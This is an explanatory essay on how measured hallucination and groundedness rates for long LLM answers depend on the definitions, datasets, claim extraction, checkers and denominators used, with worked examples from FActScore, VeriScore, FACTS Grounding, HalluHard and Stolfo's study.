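# How Measured Hallucination and Groundedness in Long Answers Depend on the Dataset

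## What groundedness means and what a test dataset contains

A hallucination is, loosely, a fluent but unsupported statement written by a large language model. Hallucinations are hardest to count in long-form answers, which are longer than one sentence and usually at least a paragraph, because these answers mix supported and unsupported statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) broke down biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time and found about 35 separate facts in each. In 40% of the sentences, some facts were supported by Wikipedia and others were not.

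Researchers therefore score long answers piece by piece. An evaluator asks a model a set of questions, splits each answer into claims (short statements that make sense alone), and uses a checker, usually another language model, to test whether a chosen text supports each claim. The hallucination rate is the share that fails. It can be measured over claims, sentences, whole answers or attempted questions, so a rate means little without its unit.

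These rates can be hard to reconcile. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that some GPT-5 models got about 1% of claims wrong on a question set called LongFact, but *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured far higher rates for the same model family on another test of long answers. The difference in questions may explain the gap, but the two tests also define "hallucination" differently, so the definitions have to be compared first.

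### Three meanings of hallucination

Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world, regardless of whether any text supports it. Groundedness is whether a specified text supports the statement. That text may be documents supplied with the question, search results, or the model's training data. A statement can have one property without the other, and researchers have used "hallucination" to mean a lack of either.

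*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" changed. Machine-translation researchers first used the word for output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization, it came to cover any part of a summary that the source article does not support, even if it is true. Then models began to answer from memory, without a source text, and many papers applied the word to any factual error. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, but a researcher who works on general question answering might not.

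One short answer can illustrate all the disagreements. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) uses a news passage that credits Taylor Swift with the previous year's best-selling vinyl LP but gives its title as *1988 (Taylor's Version)* instead of *1989*. Suppose a model given that passage writes: "Taylor Swift had last year's best-selling vinyl LP. She was born in Pennsylvania. The title of the LP was *1988 (Taylor's Version)*."

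| Claim | Hallucination means "not in the supplied document" | Hallucination means "not in the document or the training data" | Hallucination means "not true of the world" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift had the best-selling LP (true, in the passage) | No | No | No |
| Swift was born in Pennsylvania (true, not in the passage) | Yes | No, if the training data mention it | No |
| The title was *1988* (false, in the passage) | No | No | Yes |

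The claim-level hallucination rate is one third if claims are checked against the supplied document, zero if the training data count as well, and one third if claims are checked against the truth. The two rates of one third come from different claims. If the model had corrected the title to *1989* without saying so, that claim would be true and presumably supported by the training data, but the passage would contradict it. The evaluator would then have to decide which text takes precedence. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state both its reference and its rule for such conflicts.

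Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue that hallucination should be defined without reference to factuality. In their view, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is wrong but has not hallucinated if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games have taken place, since the answer matches its training data. If a supplied document puts the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but is a hallucination. Their practical reason for separating the two problems is that the remedies differ. Having a model decline to answer when it is unsure reduces hallucination but does not add to its knowledge. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, makes the same distinction, and counts a statement as hallucinated only if neither the training data nor the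 text supplied with the question grounds it.

A decent objection to checking answers against the supplied document alone is that, as Fan and Delsad's group point out, such a test largely measures whether a model follows the instruction to stick to the given text. In the Pennsylvania claim, for example, the model invented nothing but went beyond the passage. That is still a fault in a contract summary, but probably not in an answer to a general question.

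Adding the training data to the definition fixes this, but outsiders can rarely search what a commercial model trained on. Stolfo worked with models whose training data, or something close to it, could be searched. Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia articles and assume that the models have read them. Fan and colleagues reply that a model may have learned a fact somewhere else, so a mismatch with one article does not prove a mismatch with the training data. In HalluHard, they instead tell the model to cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim fails if the reference is wrong or the source lacks the stated content. Anyone can check this, but the test is harsher because a model that learned a true fact fails if it cites the wrong paper.

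For LongFact, OpenAI instead had a second model with a web browser mark each claim as true, false or unsure, which is close to a test of factuality. The low LongFact rate and the high HalluHard rates therefore measure different kinds of failure, apart from any difference in the questions.

Each of these definitions also requires a choice about how to count claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, in some cases because the claim was too vague to check. For the same claims and evidence, the claim-level hallucination rate is about 3% if only contradicted claims count and 45% if all unsupported claims count. Song and colleagues count all unsupported claims,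 while Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations and leave undecidable ones as "unknown".

### The main question sets

A dataset supplies the questions, which set the topics and how obscure they are. It may also supply documents to answer from and reference answers. It implies how long an answer should be and determines whether refusing to answer can be correct. Seven datasets are often used in research on long answers, including some that were not designed for it.

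- *ASQA*, by Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), has 6,316 factual questions with more than one right answer, such as who ruled France in 1830 (two people did). A good answer explains the ambiguity and covers each reading in a short paragraph.
- *HotpotQA*, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has about 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple".
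- StrategyQA, from *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* by Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), has 2,780 yes/no questions whose reasoning steps the wording leaves out. To answer the title question, a model must work out for itself that it should compare two dates.
- *ELI5*, by Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), takes 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask things like how jellyfish function without brains.
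- The FActScore biographies come from one prompt, "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name. Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the very obscure.
- LongFact consists of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Each asks for a detailed account of a specific object, such as a person or place, or of a broad concept.
- ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT and chose to share, so its prompts cover whatever people wanted help with.

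### What comes along with the questions

Scores can depend heavily on how obscure a dataset's subjects are. With the same prompt and the same human checking against Wikipedia, Min and colleagues found that the share of supported facts in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training text. Writing biographies of minor officials would therefore be a harder test than writing biographies of celebrities, though the task is nominally the same. Some datasets also select for difficulty deliberately. StrategyQA includes only questions that the models used to screen them answered incorrectly, and HotpotQA's test questions are ones that a 2018 system could not answer with confidence. Both datasets were filtered using systems that are now long out of date.

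Supplied documents matter most when the score measures groundedness in them. ASQA's annotators wrote their answers from Wikipedia passages and a list of the question's possible readings, each with its short answer. The passages alone contain 78% of the words in the annotators' answers, and the passages and list together contain 92%. ELI5's creators instead collected web text after the answers were written, and in a sample of 500 questions they judged that 65% of the documents contained the complete answer. So on roughly a third of ELI5 questions, a model has to go beyond its documents to answer in full, and a checker that looks only at those documents will give the complete answer a lower score. Tests that use the same dataset can also supply different documents. Yang and colleagues offer HotpotQA in one version with two useful paragraphs among eight distractors and in another where the system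 must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Stolfo used neither version and gave the models only the paragraphs that contain the answer.

A groundedness checker compares the model's answer with evidence and can ignore the reference answer. The reference still affects the results when a researcher analyses only the answers that contain the correct string, as Stolfo mostly does. This filter is strict when the string is a rare proper name and very loose when it is "yes" or "no". References also differ in how narrowly they define a good answer. Stelmakh and colleagues compared pairs of human answers to the same question using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 49.6 for ASQA and 16.9 for ELI5, where two Reddit users may both explain something well with hardly a phrase in common.

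Expected length varies even more. Human answers average about 130 words in ELI5, 65 in ASQA and 2 in HotpotQA. HotpotQA and StrategyQA become long-form tests only because researchers ask the model to write out its reasoning, which the checker then grades. Length can also affect the score, since Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography are less often supported than facts near the start. Answers of the same length can also differ in how many claims there are to check. Song and colleagues counted verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers and got 2.24 for LongFact, 2.08 for biographies, 1.71 for ELI5, 0.92 for ShareGPT and 0.03 for creative-writing prompts.

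Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. FActScore leaves them out of the average. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the biographies and the older InstructGPT under 1%, so the two models' scores do not cover quite the same people, and ChatGPT presumably skipped some of the hard ones. HalluLens includes both questions built from Wikipedia, which an ideal model never refuses, and questions about things that do not exist, which a model should always refuse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%, while the older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. Among attempted questions, the error rates are 54% and 76%, so the gap between the models shrinks from 49 percentage points to 22.

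### Levels, rankings and effects

"The result depends on the dataset" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The level is a model's score. If two models have claim-level hallucination rates of 5% and 10% on biographies and 40% and 60% on legal questions, both levels are much higher on the legal questions, but the first model is still better. ChatGPT's fall from 80% to 16% is a change of level, which by itself doesn't show how ChatGPT compares with other models.

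Song and colleagues report that a model's score on one task, such as biographies, does not necessarily correlate with its score on another, such as long-form question answering. *HALoGEN* (2025) tested 14 models across several domains. GPT-4 and Alpaca 7B, a small open model, invented scientific references less often than most, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the most factual on summaries and biographies. Alpaca's rank among the models depends on the task, but GPT-4's hardly changed in these comparisons.

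An effect is what happens when one thing changes, such as the size of a model within a family or the turn in a conversation. An effect can hold across datasets even when the ranking of model families changes, because every family may still improve with size. Effects can also reverse. In HalluHard, the hallucination rate rises over successive turns where the model must cite sources, apparently because it repeats its own earlier bad citations, and falls over successive turns in coding, where the requests tend to get narrower. The coding rate counts whole answers and the other rates count claims, so these trends differ in unit as well as subject. The benefit of size may also depend on the task. Fan and colleagues cite *HALoGEN* for the finding that larger models generally hallucinate less when the task is to answer, but not necessarily when the model ought to refuse.

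Each of the three supports a different kind of general statement. "This model gets 1% of its claims wrong" requires a stable level, and the change in ChatGPT's score within a single set of biographies is a reason to distrust it. "This model hallucinates less than that one" can be true even if levels vary widely, as long as the order stays the same. "Larger models hallucinate less" requires only that the direction hold within each family, which is a weaker condition than a stable order of all models, though HalluHard's coding conversations are a reason not to assume even that.

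## How long answers are scored

Evaluators use five main methods to score long answers. The methods differ in what they check (a sentence, a claim or the whole answer) and what they check it against. Even when two datasets are scored with the same code, the dataset influences the scores, because its questions affect which documents the checker reads, how many claims an answer contains and how easily a search engine can find the evidence.

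### Sentence-by-sentence entailment

The simplest method checks whether a document entails each sentence of an answer, meaning that the sentence must be true if the document is. Stolfo used a model called TRUE, which takes a document and a sentence and outputs 1 if the document supports the sentence and 0 if it does not.

Stolfo's procedure compares each sentence with every document in the prompt, which for ASQA means three Wikipedia paragraphs. It then searches the model's training data for the five passages most similar to the sentence and compares the sentence with each of those. A sentence counts as supported if at least one document or passage supports it. The procedure groups sentences by whether they are supported by the prompt documents only, by the training data only, by both, or by neither. Each group's score is its share of all the sentences the model wrote.

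Because TRUE checks against one document at a time, a sentence that combines facts from two paragraphs can fail even if the paragraphs together prove it. HotpotQA questions require combining facts this way, so the rule may well lower a model's score more there than on a dataset where one paragraph usually suffices. The search of the training data can also miss the right passage. For one model family, Stolfo searched a corpus that makes up only about 60% of the training text. Annotators who reviewed 100 cases agreed with TRUE's verdicts 82% of the time.

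Scoring by sentence is also rather coarse, because one wrong fact is enough to fail the whole sentence. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies. If 5% of facts were wrong at random, about a fifth of such sentences would contain an error. A model that puts many facts in each sentence will therefore score worse than one that puts in few, even if both get the same share of facts wrong.

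### Atomic facts checked against Wikipedia

FActScore avoids this problem by using a smaller unit. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. For each fact, the checker retrieves passages from Wikipedia and gives them to a language model, which labels the fact true or false. An answer's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answered. In the original human version, which cost about $4 per biography, annotators corrected the splits and then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt.

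The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they meet the assumptions fairly well, so the choice of dataset was part of the method. Weighting all facts equally seems much less suitable for medical advice, where a wrong dose would count no more than a wrong publication date.

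Wikipedia's coverage also affects the score. One biography stated that Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities, which may well be true, but the annotators marked it as unsupported because his Wikipedia page does not mention it. Pages on obscure people are presumably shorter, so true details about them are more likely to be marked unsupported. Part of the drop in ChatGPT's score from famous to obscure people could therefore come from Wikipedia's missing information, although invented details surely account for a large part of it.

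### Claims checked by web search

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), released with the LongFact prompts, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone (replacing "he" with a name, for example) and drops those it considers irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, the model writes up to five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

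VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, simplifies this. Its extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns in the same step. It extracts only claims that evidence could settle. Each claim serves as its own search query, and a language model then reads up to ten results and labels the claim as supported or unsupported.

Scoring long answers this way is still slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, estimate that scoring a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims requires about 60 model calls and searches, which take around 100 seconds. Their faster version uses whole sentences as search queries, then has one trained model extract and judge all the claims in a single pass.

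Web search covers far more than Wikipedia, but some datasets produce claims that are harder to search for. SAFE and VeriScore read only the snippets on a results page, so they can miss evidence in a table or deep inside a paper. In Song and colleagues' sample, biography claims averaged 7 words and claims from ELI5 answers averaged 12. Longer claims often assert a connection between two things. One claim, that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, failed because no snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, which is weak evidence that the model made anything up.

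Rajendhran and colleagues ran the VeriScore procedure on answers to two collections of prompts. It marked 68% of claims as supported in one collection and 59% in the other. The models that wrote the answers probably also differed, so the prompts may not account for the whole gap.

### Whole answers checked against a supplied document

If the question comes with a document, a language model can check the answer against the document without any search. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for 1,719 prompts. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a request such as summarizing the document or answering a question about it, and an instruction to use only the document.

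Each judge model gives one verdict on the whole answer. The answer passes if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, and fails otherwise. Two of the three judges reach the verdict by labelling each sentence. In the example in their instructions, the document contains only the facts that apples are red and bananas are yellow, so "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, while "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. Each judge's score is the share of answers that pass, and the benchmark averages the three scores because models tend to rate their own answers more favourably.

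Under this rule alone, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. Asked why revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply that the company "faced challenges", which is grounded but useless. The judges therefore also decide, from a separate prompt, whether the answer addresses the request. If all three find that it does not, the answer counts as inaccurate. Because they must all agree, this check filters out only the worst answers. The check lowered the nine tested models' average scores by between 0.4 and 2.9 percentage points and reversed the order of the top two.

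In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the same prompts for a second version of the benchmark but used two newer judge models and revised the judges' instructions. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even though the dataset is the same.

The dataset affects scores here mainly through what its prompts request. One request is to name the famous economists mentioned in a document of about 900 tokens, which a list of names would satisfy. Another is to summarize three kinds of pregnancy complications across two groups of patients, which takes many more claims, any of which can make the answer fail. The prompt writers also avoided requests that need expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, so a high score does not show that a model stays grounded when it has to work something out from a document.

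### Citations checked at the source

HalluHard has the model cite a source for each factual claim. Its checker tests separately whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but says that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The reference passes because the paper exists, but the content fails because the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

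The checker works as follows:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation, and the evaluators sample five from each answer.
2. A second stage searches the web for each claim, up to five times, and stops early once it has enough evidence. It can open web pages and PDFs, which SAFE cannot.
3. The checker cuts the downloaded text to the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in all.
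4. A language model gives one verdict on the reference and one on the content. The claim counts as a hallucination if either fails, and partial support counts as failure.

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims that the checker extracted and could verify. The extractor skips uncited claims, so false ones aren't counted, even though they break the instructions.

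To test the checker, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions. The checker matched the students' agreed labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content verdicts, so the checker's 87.9% is not far from what another person might achieve.

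Most of the disagreements were about strictness. In one case, the model attributed some sample questions for teachers to a book by Carol Dweck. The questions follow the book's advice but do not appear in it. The students accepted the claim as a paraphrase, but the checker rejected it. The checker also rejected a reference to a real article because of a one-page error in the last page number (645 instead of 644).

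This is good evidence that the checker works on research questions, though ten answers is a small sample. For legal cases, one annotator reviewed 100 of the checker's decisions and agreed with 94% of the reference verdicts and 86% of the content verdicts. This test is easier to pass than one where the annotator labels without seeing the checker's decision, because a reviewer may defer to a plausible explanation. Neither test covered medical guidelines or coding. With disagreement on roughly one content verdict in eight, I would trust large gaps between models far more than gaps of a few points.

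The subject area determines what the checker can verify. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from search results. Programmers rarely cite sources for code, so for coding questions the checker instead looks for packages, functions or installation commands that do not exist. An answer with even one such error fails. HalluHard's overall average therefore combines three claim-level rates with one response-level rate.

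### What counts as a claim

FActScore and SAFE are meant to turn everything in an answer into claims. That works for biographies, which consist almost entirely of facts, but other answers also contain opinions, advice, jokes and comparisons. In one science answer, SAFE extracted the claim that betacyanin, a plant pigment, is like a superhero cape, which no search result will confirm.

VeriScore counts only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state with enough detail about time, place and people to identify it in the real world. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, this excludes personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions. Song and colleagues found that human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons, even for biographies.

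GPT-4 wrote 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence when it continued passages from recent non-fiction books, compared with 0.03 in creative writing. Its stories were the longest texts in the comparison, averaging 34 sentences, but a typical story contained only about one verifiable claim. A claim-level hallucination rate for such a dataset would depend on very few claims, some of which are probably extraction mistakes.

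The same answer can get different hallucination rates depending on which of its statements the extractor includes. If the extractor includes only 10 verifiable claims, and a search supports 8 of them, the rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. If it also includes 5 opinions that no search can support, the rate rises to 7 out of 15, or 47%. If it instead adds 5 trivial statements such as "3.2 is a number" (a real example from SAFE), and the checker accepts them, the rate falls to 2 out of 15, or 13%.

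Vague claims have a similar effect. "A systematic review on this subject appeared in 2019" may be true, but a checker can't confirm it without knowing which review it refers to. Splitting a sentence too finely can instead penalize one opinion twice. From one sentence about Longwood House, SAFE produced separate claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The first two count as supported, but the last two express a single opinion and may both be marked unsupported.

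These errors will not cancel out between datasets. ShareGPT prompts often ask for advice or help with writing, so an extractor that extracts everything as a claim will add more unverifiable claims there than on biographies. The model can then appear to hallucinate more on ShareGPT simply because it gave the advice the user wanted.

### F1@K and the expected number of claims

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by making two safe claims and stopping. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine accuracy with a measure of how much the answer says. If C is the set of claims in an answer and S is the number of supported claims, then:

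- Precision: P = S / |C|
- Recall: R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims at which an answer gets full marks for recall. VeriScore sets K for each domain to the median number of claims that the tested models produce in that domain. K is 11 for ShareGPT prompts and 32 for LongFact.

An answer with 15 claims, 12 of them supported, has a precision of 0.80 in any dataset. With K = 11, its recall is 1 and it scores 0.89. With K = 32, its recall is 12/32, or 0.375, and it scores 0.51. The table compares this answer with a longer, less accurate one.

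| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@K, K = 11 | F1@K, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 of 15 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Long | 32 of 45 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The short answer scores higher than the longer one with the ShareGPT setting and much lower with the LongFact setting. Changing K can therefore reverse the order of two models even if their answers stay the same. Varying K can be reasonable, since LongFact prompts ask for detail and a 12-fact reply may really be incomplete. But the fall from 0.89 to 0.51 then reflects incompleteness rather than a rise in hallucination. Reporting precision separately would keep readers from confusing the two.

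Papers also use the same name for different formulas. Rajendhran and colleagues calculate recall from all verifiable claims, |C| / K, instead of only the supported ones. With K = 32, the short answer then scores 0.59 instead of 0.51. Their formula also penalizes added unsupported claims less. Adding 17 of them to that answer would lower its score from 0.59 to 0.55, compared with a drop from 0.51 to 0.38 under the VeriScore formula.

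Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that K depends on the models being tested. Replacing a few terse models with wordy ones raises the median and can lower every other model's score. They propose building the target from sources instead. Their system retrieves documents for each question, extracts facts from them, and has a language model rate how relevant and how central each fact is. Recall is the share of the important facts that the answer covers.

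This removes the dependence on other models but makes the retrieved documents matter more. The target is the size of the reference set, which averages 7.4 facts for a LongFact question and 11.4 for a biography. VeriScore's target is instead higher for LongFact (32) than for biographies (26). Jafari and colleagues also check precision against documents retrieved for the question instead of searching for each claim. They found support for 38.6% of GPT-4o-mini's claims on LongFact and 13.3% on biographies. Some of the unsupported claims are presumably true but missing from those few documents.

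### Length and whole-answer rates

Response-level rates also depend on length, because an answer with more claims has more chances to include an unsupported one. If each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with n claims has a 0.95^n chance of containing no unsupported claims. That chance is about 60% for 10 claims and 21% for 30.

A model with the same 5% claim-level rate on two datasets would therefore have a response-level hallucination rate of 40% on one and 79% on the other, purely because answers on the second are longer. To keep 60% of its 30-claim answers free of hallucinations, the model would have to cut its claim-level rate from 5% to about 1.7%. Answer length can affect FACTS Grounding scores in the same way, because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, and it can also affect HalluHard's coding results.

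Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because one wrong fact near the start of a biography can lead to several more. Min and colleagues suggest this as one reason why later facts are less accurate. When errors cluster in a few answers, more of the others are clean. In an extreme case where a tenth of the answers have half their claims wrong and the rest are perfect, the claim-level error rate is still 5%, but 90% of answers are clean at any length. The decline in accuracy towards the end of an answer has the opposite effect, because it raises the claim-level error rate of longer answers. The calculation shows only how large the effect of length could be, and measuring the actual effect requires data.

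### Choosing the denominator

After the checker has labelled every claim, the evaluator can either score each answer and average the scores, or pool the claims from all answers into one ratio. Suppose a model writes one answer with 9 of 10 claims supported and another with 20 of 40 supported. The average of the two answers is 70%, but the pooled share is 29 out of 50, or 58%. Min and colleagues average over answers, while *OpenFActScore* describes a single ratio of supported facts to all facts. Pooling gives long answers more weight, so the choice matters most on datasets where answer length varies a lot. HalluHard also pools, but it samples at most five claims per answer, so long answers cannot dominate the score.

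FActScore also counts irrelevant claims against the model. PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, scored 71.5%, and ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Leaving irrelevant facts out of the denominator would raise these scores to roughly 85% and 65% and widen the gap from 13 points to about 21. PerplexityAI often copied search results unrelated to the person in question, a fault that most people would not call hallucination.

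Refusals, which FActScore leaves out, make the largest difference. FACTS Grounding counts an answer that ignores the request as inaccurate, while HalluHard does not count an admission of uncertainty as a hallucination. The effect is easiest to see with short factual questions, for which Cheng and colleagues report both correct answers and refusals. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the questions correctly and declined 1.4%. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and declined 67.6%. Treating everything else as wrong gives three possible error rates:

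| Wrong answers as a share of | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 22% | 16% |
| Attempted questions | 22% | 50% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 94% | 20% |

GPT-5 mini looks somewhat better by the first measure, much worse by the second and far better by the third. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the rate for attempted questions. The rate for questions not answered correctly shows how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, but does not reflect how much the model knows. A model that knew 99% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 100%, the worst possible result.

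The choice of questions affects all three rates. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer correctly. This excluded easy questions, which would have added correct answers to the denominators of the first two rates. A model's 22% on this set is therefore not an estimate of how often it would be wrong on the questions people normally ask.

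## One procedure applied to three question-answering datasets

One way to measure how much a dataset affects a score is to apply the same scoring procedure to several datasets. Stolfo did this in April 2024 with ASQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, using open models from 2023. On all three datasets, a substantial share of the models' sentences were ungrounded, even in responses that contained the correct answer. These rates are too old to describe current models, but the study is still worth examining because its datasets differ in ways that a shared checker does not correct for, and later studies have corrected for only some of these differences.

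### Stolfo's procedure

Stolfo tested four model families: Pythia (70 million to 12 billion parameters), Falcon (7 to 180 billion), MPT (7 and 30 billion) and Silo (1.3 billion). Each prompt contained two or three worked examples, a question and some Wikipedia paragraphs. The ASQA prompt asked for an answer "possibly using the provided search results", so a model could add something from memory without breaking an instruction.

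TRUE then sorted each sentence into one of the four categories described earlier. These examples come from Pythia 12B's answers to ASQA questions.

| Question | What the sentence claims | Where TRUE found support |
|---|---|---|
| When did the Brisbane Broncos last win a premiership? | In 2006 | Supplied documents only |
| When will the Sagrada Familia be finished? | In 2026, after construction began in 1882 | Training data only |
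| Which rivers were in the Garden of Eden? | The Pishon, Gihon, Tigris and Euphrates | Both |
| What bodies of water surround Cabo San Lucas? | The Gulf of California connects the Pacific to the Atlantic | Neither |

The categories depend on what the search of the training data happens to find. For the Broncos, it returned a passage about the team's poor start to the 2006 season that does not mention the title. Another passage in the training data very likely does, in which case the sentence belongs under "both".

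Stolfo also separated the answers that contain at least one reference string, which I will call matching answers, from those that contain none. The Cabo San Lucas question has three reference strings (Pacific Ocean, Gulf of California and Sea of Cortez). Pythia's sentence included all three but got the geography wrong. Most of Stolfo's analysis covers only matching answers, since a hallucination is easier to miss when the right name appears near it.

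### Ungrounded sentences in matching answers

On ASQA, at least one of the two sources supported about 44% of Pythia 12B's sentences. About 48% of its sentences were in answers that contained a correct string, and nearly half of those sentences were unsupported. This implies that a little over 60% of the sentences in its other answers were unsupported. A correct string is therefore only a weak sign that an answer is better grounded.

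Roughly a quarter of the sentences had support in both the supplied documents and the training data, and Stolfo reports that 34% had support in the training data. If these figures all describe the same ASQA answers, checking only the supplied documents would have found support for about 35% of the sentences instead of 44%, and the ungrounded rate would have been about 65% instead of 56%.

Falcon 180B did better. About 25% of the output in its matching answers was ungrounded, and its mistakes were also less obvious. When asked how many times Brazil had won the World Cup, it correctly answered five, which would pass the string match, and listed the years. But it added that Germany had also won five times, when Germany has won four.

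The 82% agreement with TRUE comes from five annotators, including Stolfo, who each reviewed 20 cases, with the four categories equally represented. Agreement was 98% in the cases where TRUE found no support for a sentence in a matching answer. A decision counted as wrong if TRUE credited the wrong source, for example by choosing "both" when only the documents supported the sentence. Such an error doesn't affect the ungrounded rate, so that rate is probably more reliable than the 82% suggests. But the annotators read only the passages the search returned, so they could not notice support elsewhere in the training data.

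To gauge how often the search missed something, Stolfo checked 50 ungrounded sentences for factual errors and found them in 40. One sentence described the 2000 Sydney Games as Australia's first Olympics, although the country first took part in 1896. It seems unlikely that the training data contains most of these errors, though it could contain some. The other 10 sentences may be true statements that the search failed to trace. If a fifth of all ungrounded sentences were like that, Pythia's ungrounded rate on ASQA would fall from 56% to about 45%, which is still high.

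### Size, beam search and instruction tuning

Stolfo examined three factors that might affect groundedness, but only one of them on more than one dataset.

| Factor | Datasets | Models | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | ASQA, HotpotQA | Pythia, Falcon | The largest models are clearly more grounded |
| Model size | StrategyQA | Falcon, MPT | A chart, with no stated trend |
| Beam search | ASQA | Pythia 12B | More grounded, with more copying |
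| Instruction tuning | ASQA | Several families | More grounded and more often correct |

Groundedness improved unevenly with model size. Most sentences from the Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters were ungrounded. Those with 1 to 12 billion did better, but Stolfo saw no clear trend within that range. The Falcon models with 40 and 180 billion parameters were clearly better. HotpotQA showed similar trends, which is decent evidence that the benefit of size is not specific to ASQA.

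In beam search, the model chooses words by keeping several candidate continuations and picking the most probable one overall, instead of committing to one word at a time. Stolfo tested it by setting a minimum share of grounded sentences and giving any answer below the minimum a correctness score of zero. Beam search's scores started lower than the other methods' scores but barely changed as the minimum rose, while the others dropped quickly.

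The likely reason is copying. With more candidates, the answers got shorter and a larger part of each repeated the supplied documents word for word. Copied text is grounded almost by definition. I therefore expect beam search to help less on StrategyQA, where the model has to infer something the documents do not state, but Stolfo did not test this.

Instruction tuning, further training on examples of instructions and good responses, increased both the share of sentences in matching answers and the share that were grounded. This held across several model families and sizes, but again only on ASQA.

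### Differences that a shared checker leaves in place

Stolfo describes the pattern as consistent across models and datasets. The results support this in the sense that a substantial fraction of sentences is ungrounded for every model and dataset. They do not show that the rate is about the same throughout, because Stolfo presents the results for the three datasets as bar charts without exact values and does not test the differences between them.

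The charts are also easy to misread, because the height of a bar is the share of all sentences that are in matching answers, and the ungrounded sentences are only one segment of it. Suppose that segment is 15% of all sentences on two datasets, but the whole bar is 60% on one and 30% on the other. The segments are the same size, but a quarter of the sentences in matching answers are ungrounded on the first dataset and half on the second.

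The documents also differ between datasets. On ASQA, the models got the top three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search, which may not contain the answer. On HotpotQA and StrategyQA, Stolfo supplied paragraphs known to contain the answer, because the questions need several facts at once and a poor search would have made them nearly impossible. This choice makes sense for studying the models, but any difference between ASQA and the other two datasets could come from the search.

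A match is also much easier to get by luck on StrategyQA's true-or-false questions than on HotpotQA. If a model knows the answer to 20% of true-or-false questions and guesses the rest, it will get about 60% right, and two thirds of its matching answers will be lucky guesses. There is no reason to expect a lucky guess to come with a grounded explanation. Pythia and Silo scored only slightly better than chance on StrategyQA, so Stolfo left them out, and the StrategyQA results cover only two of the four model families.

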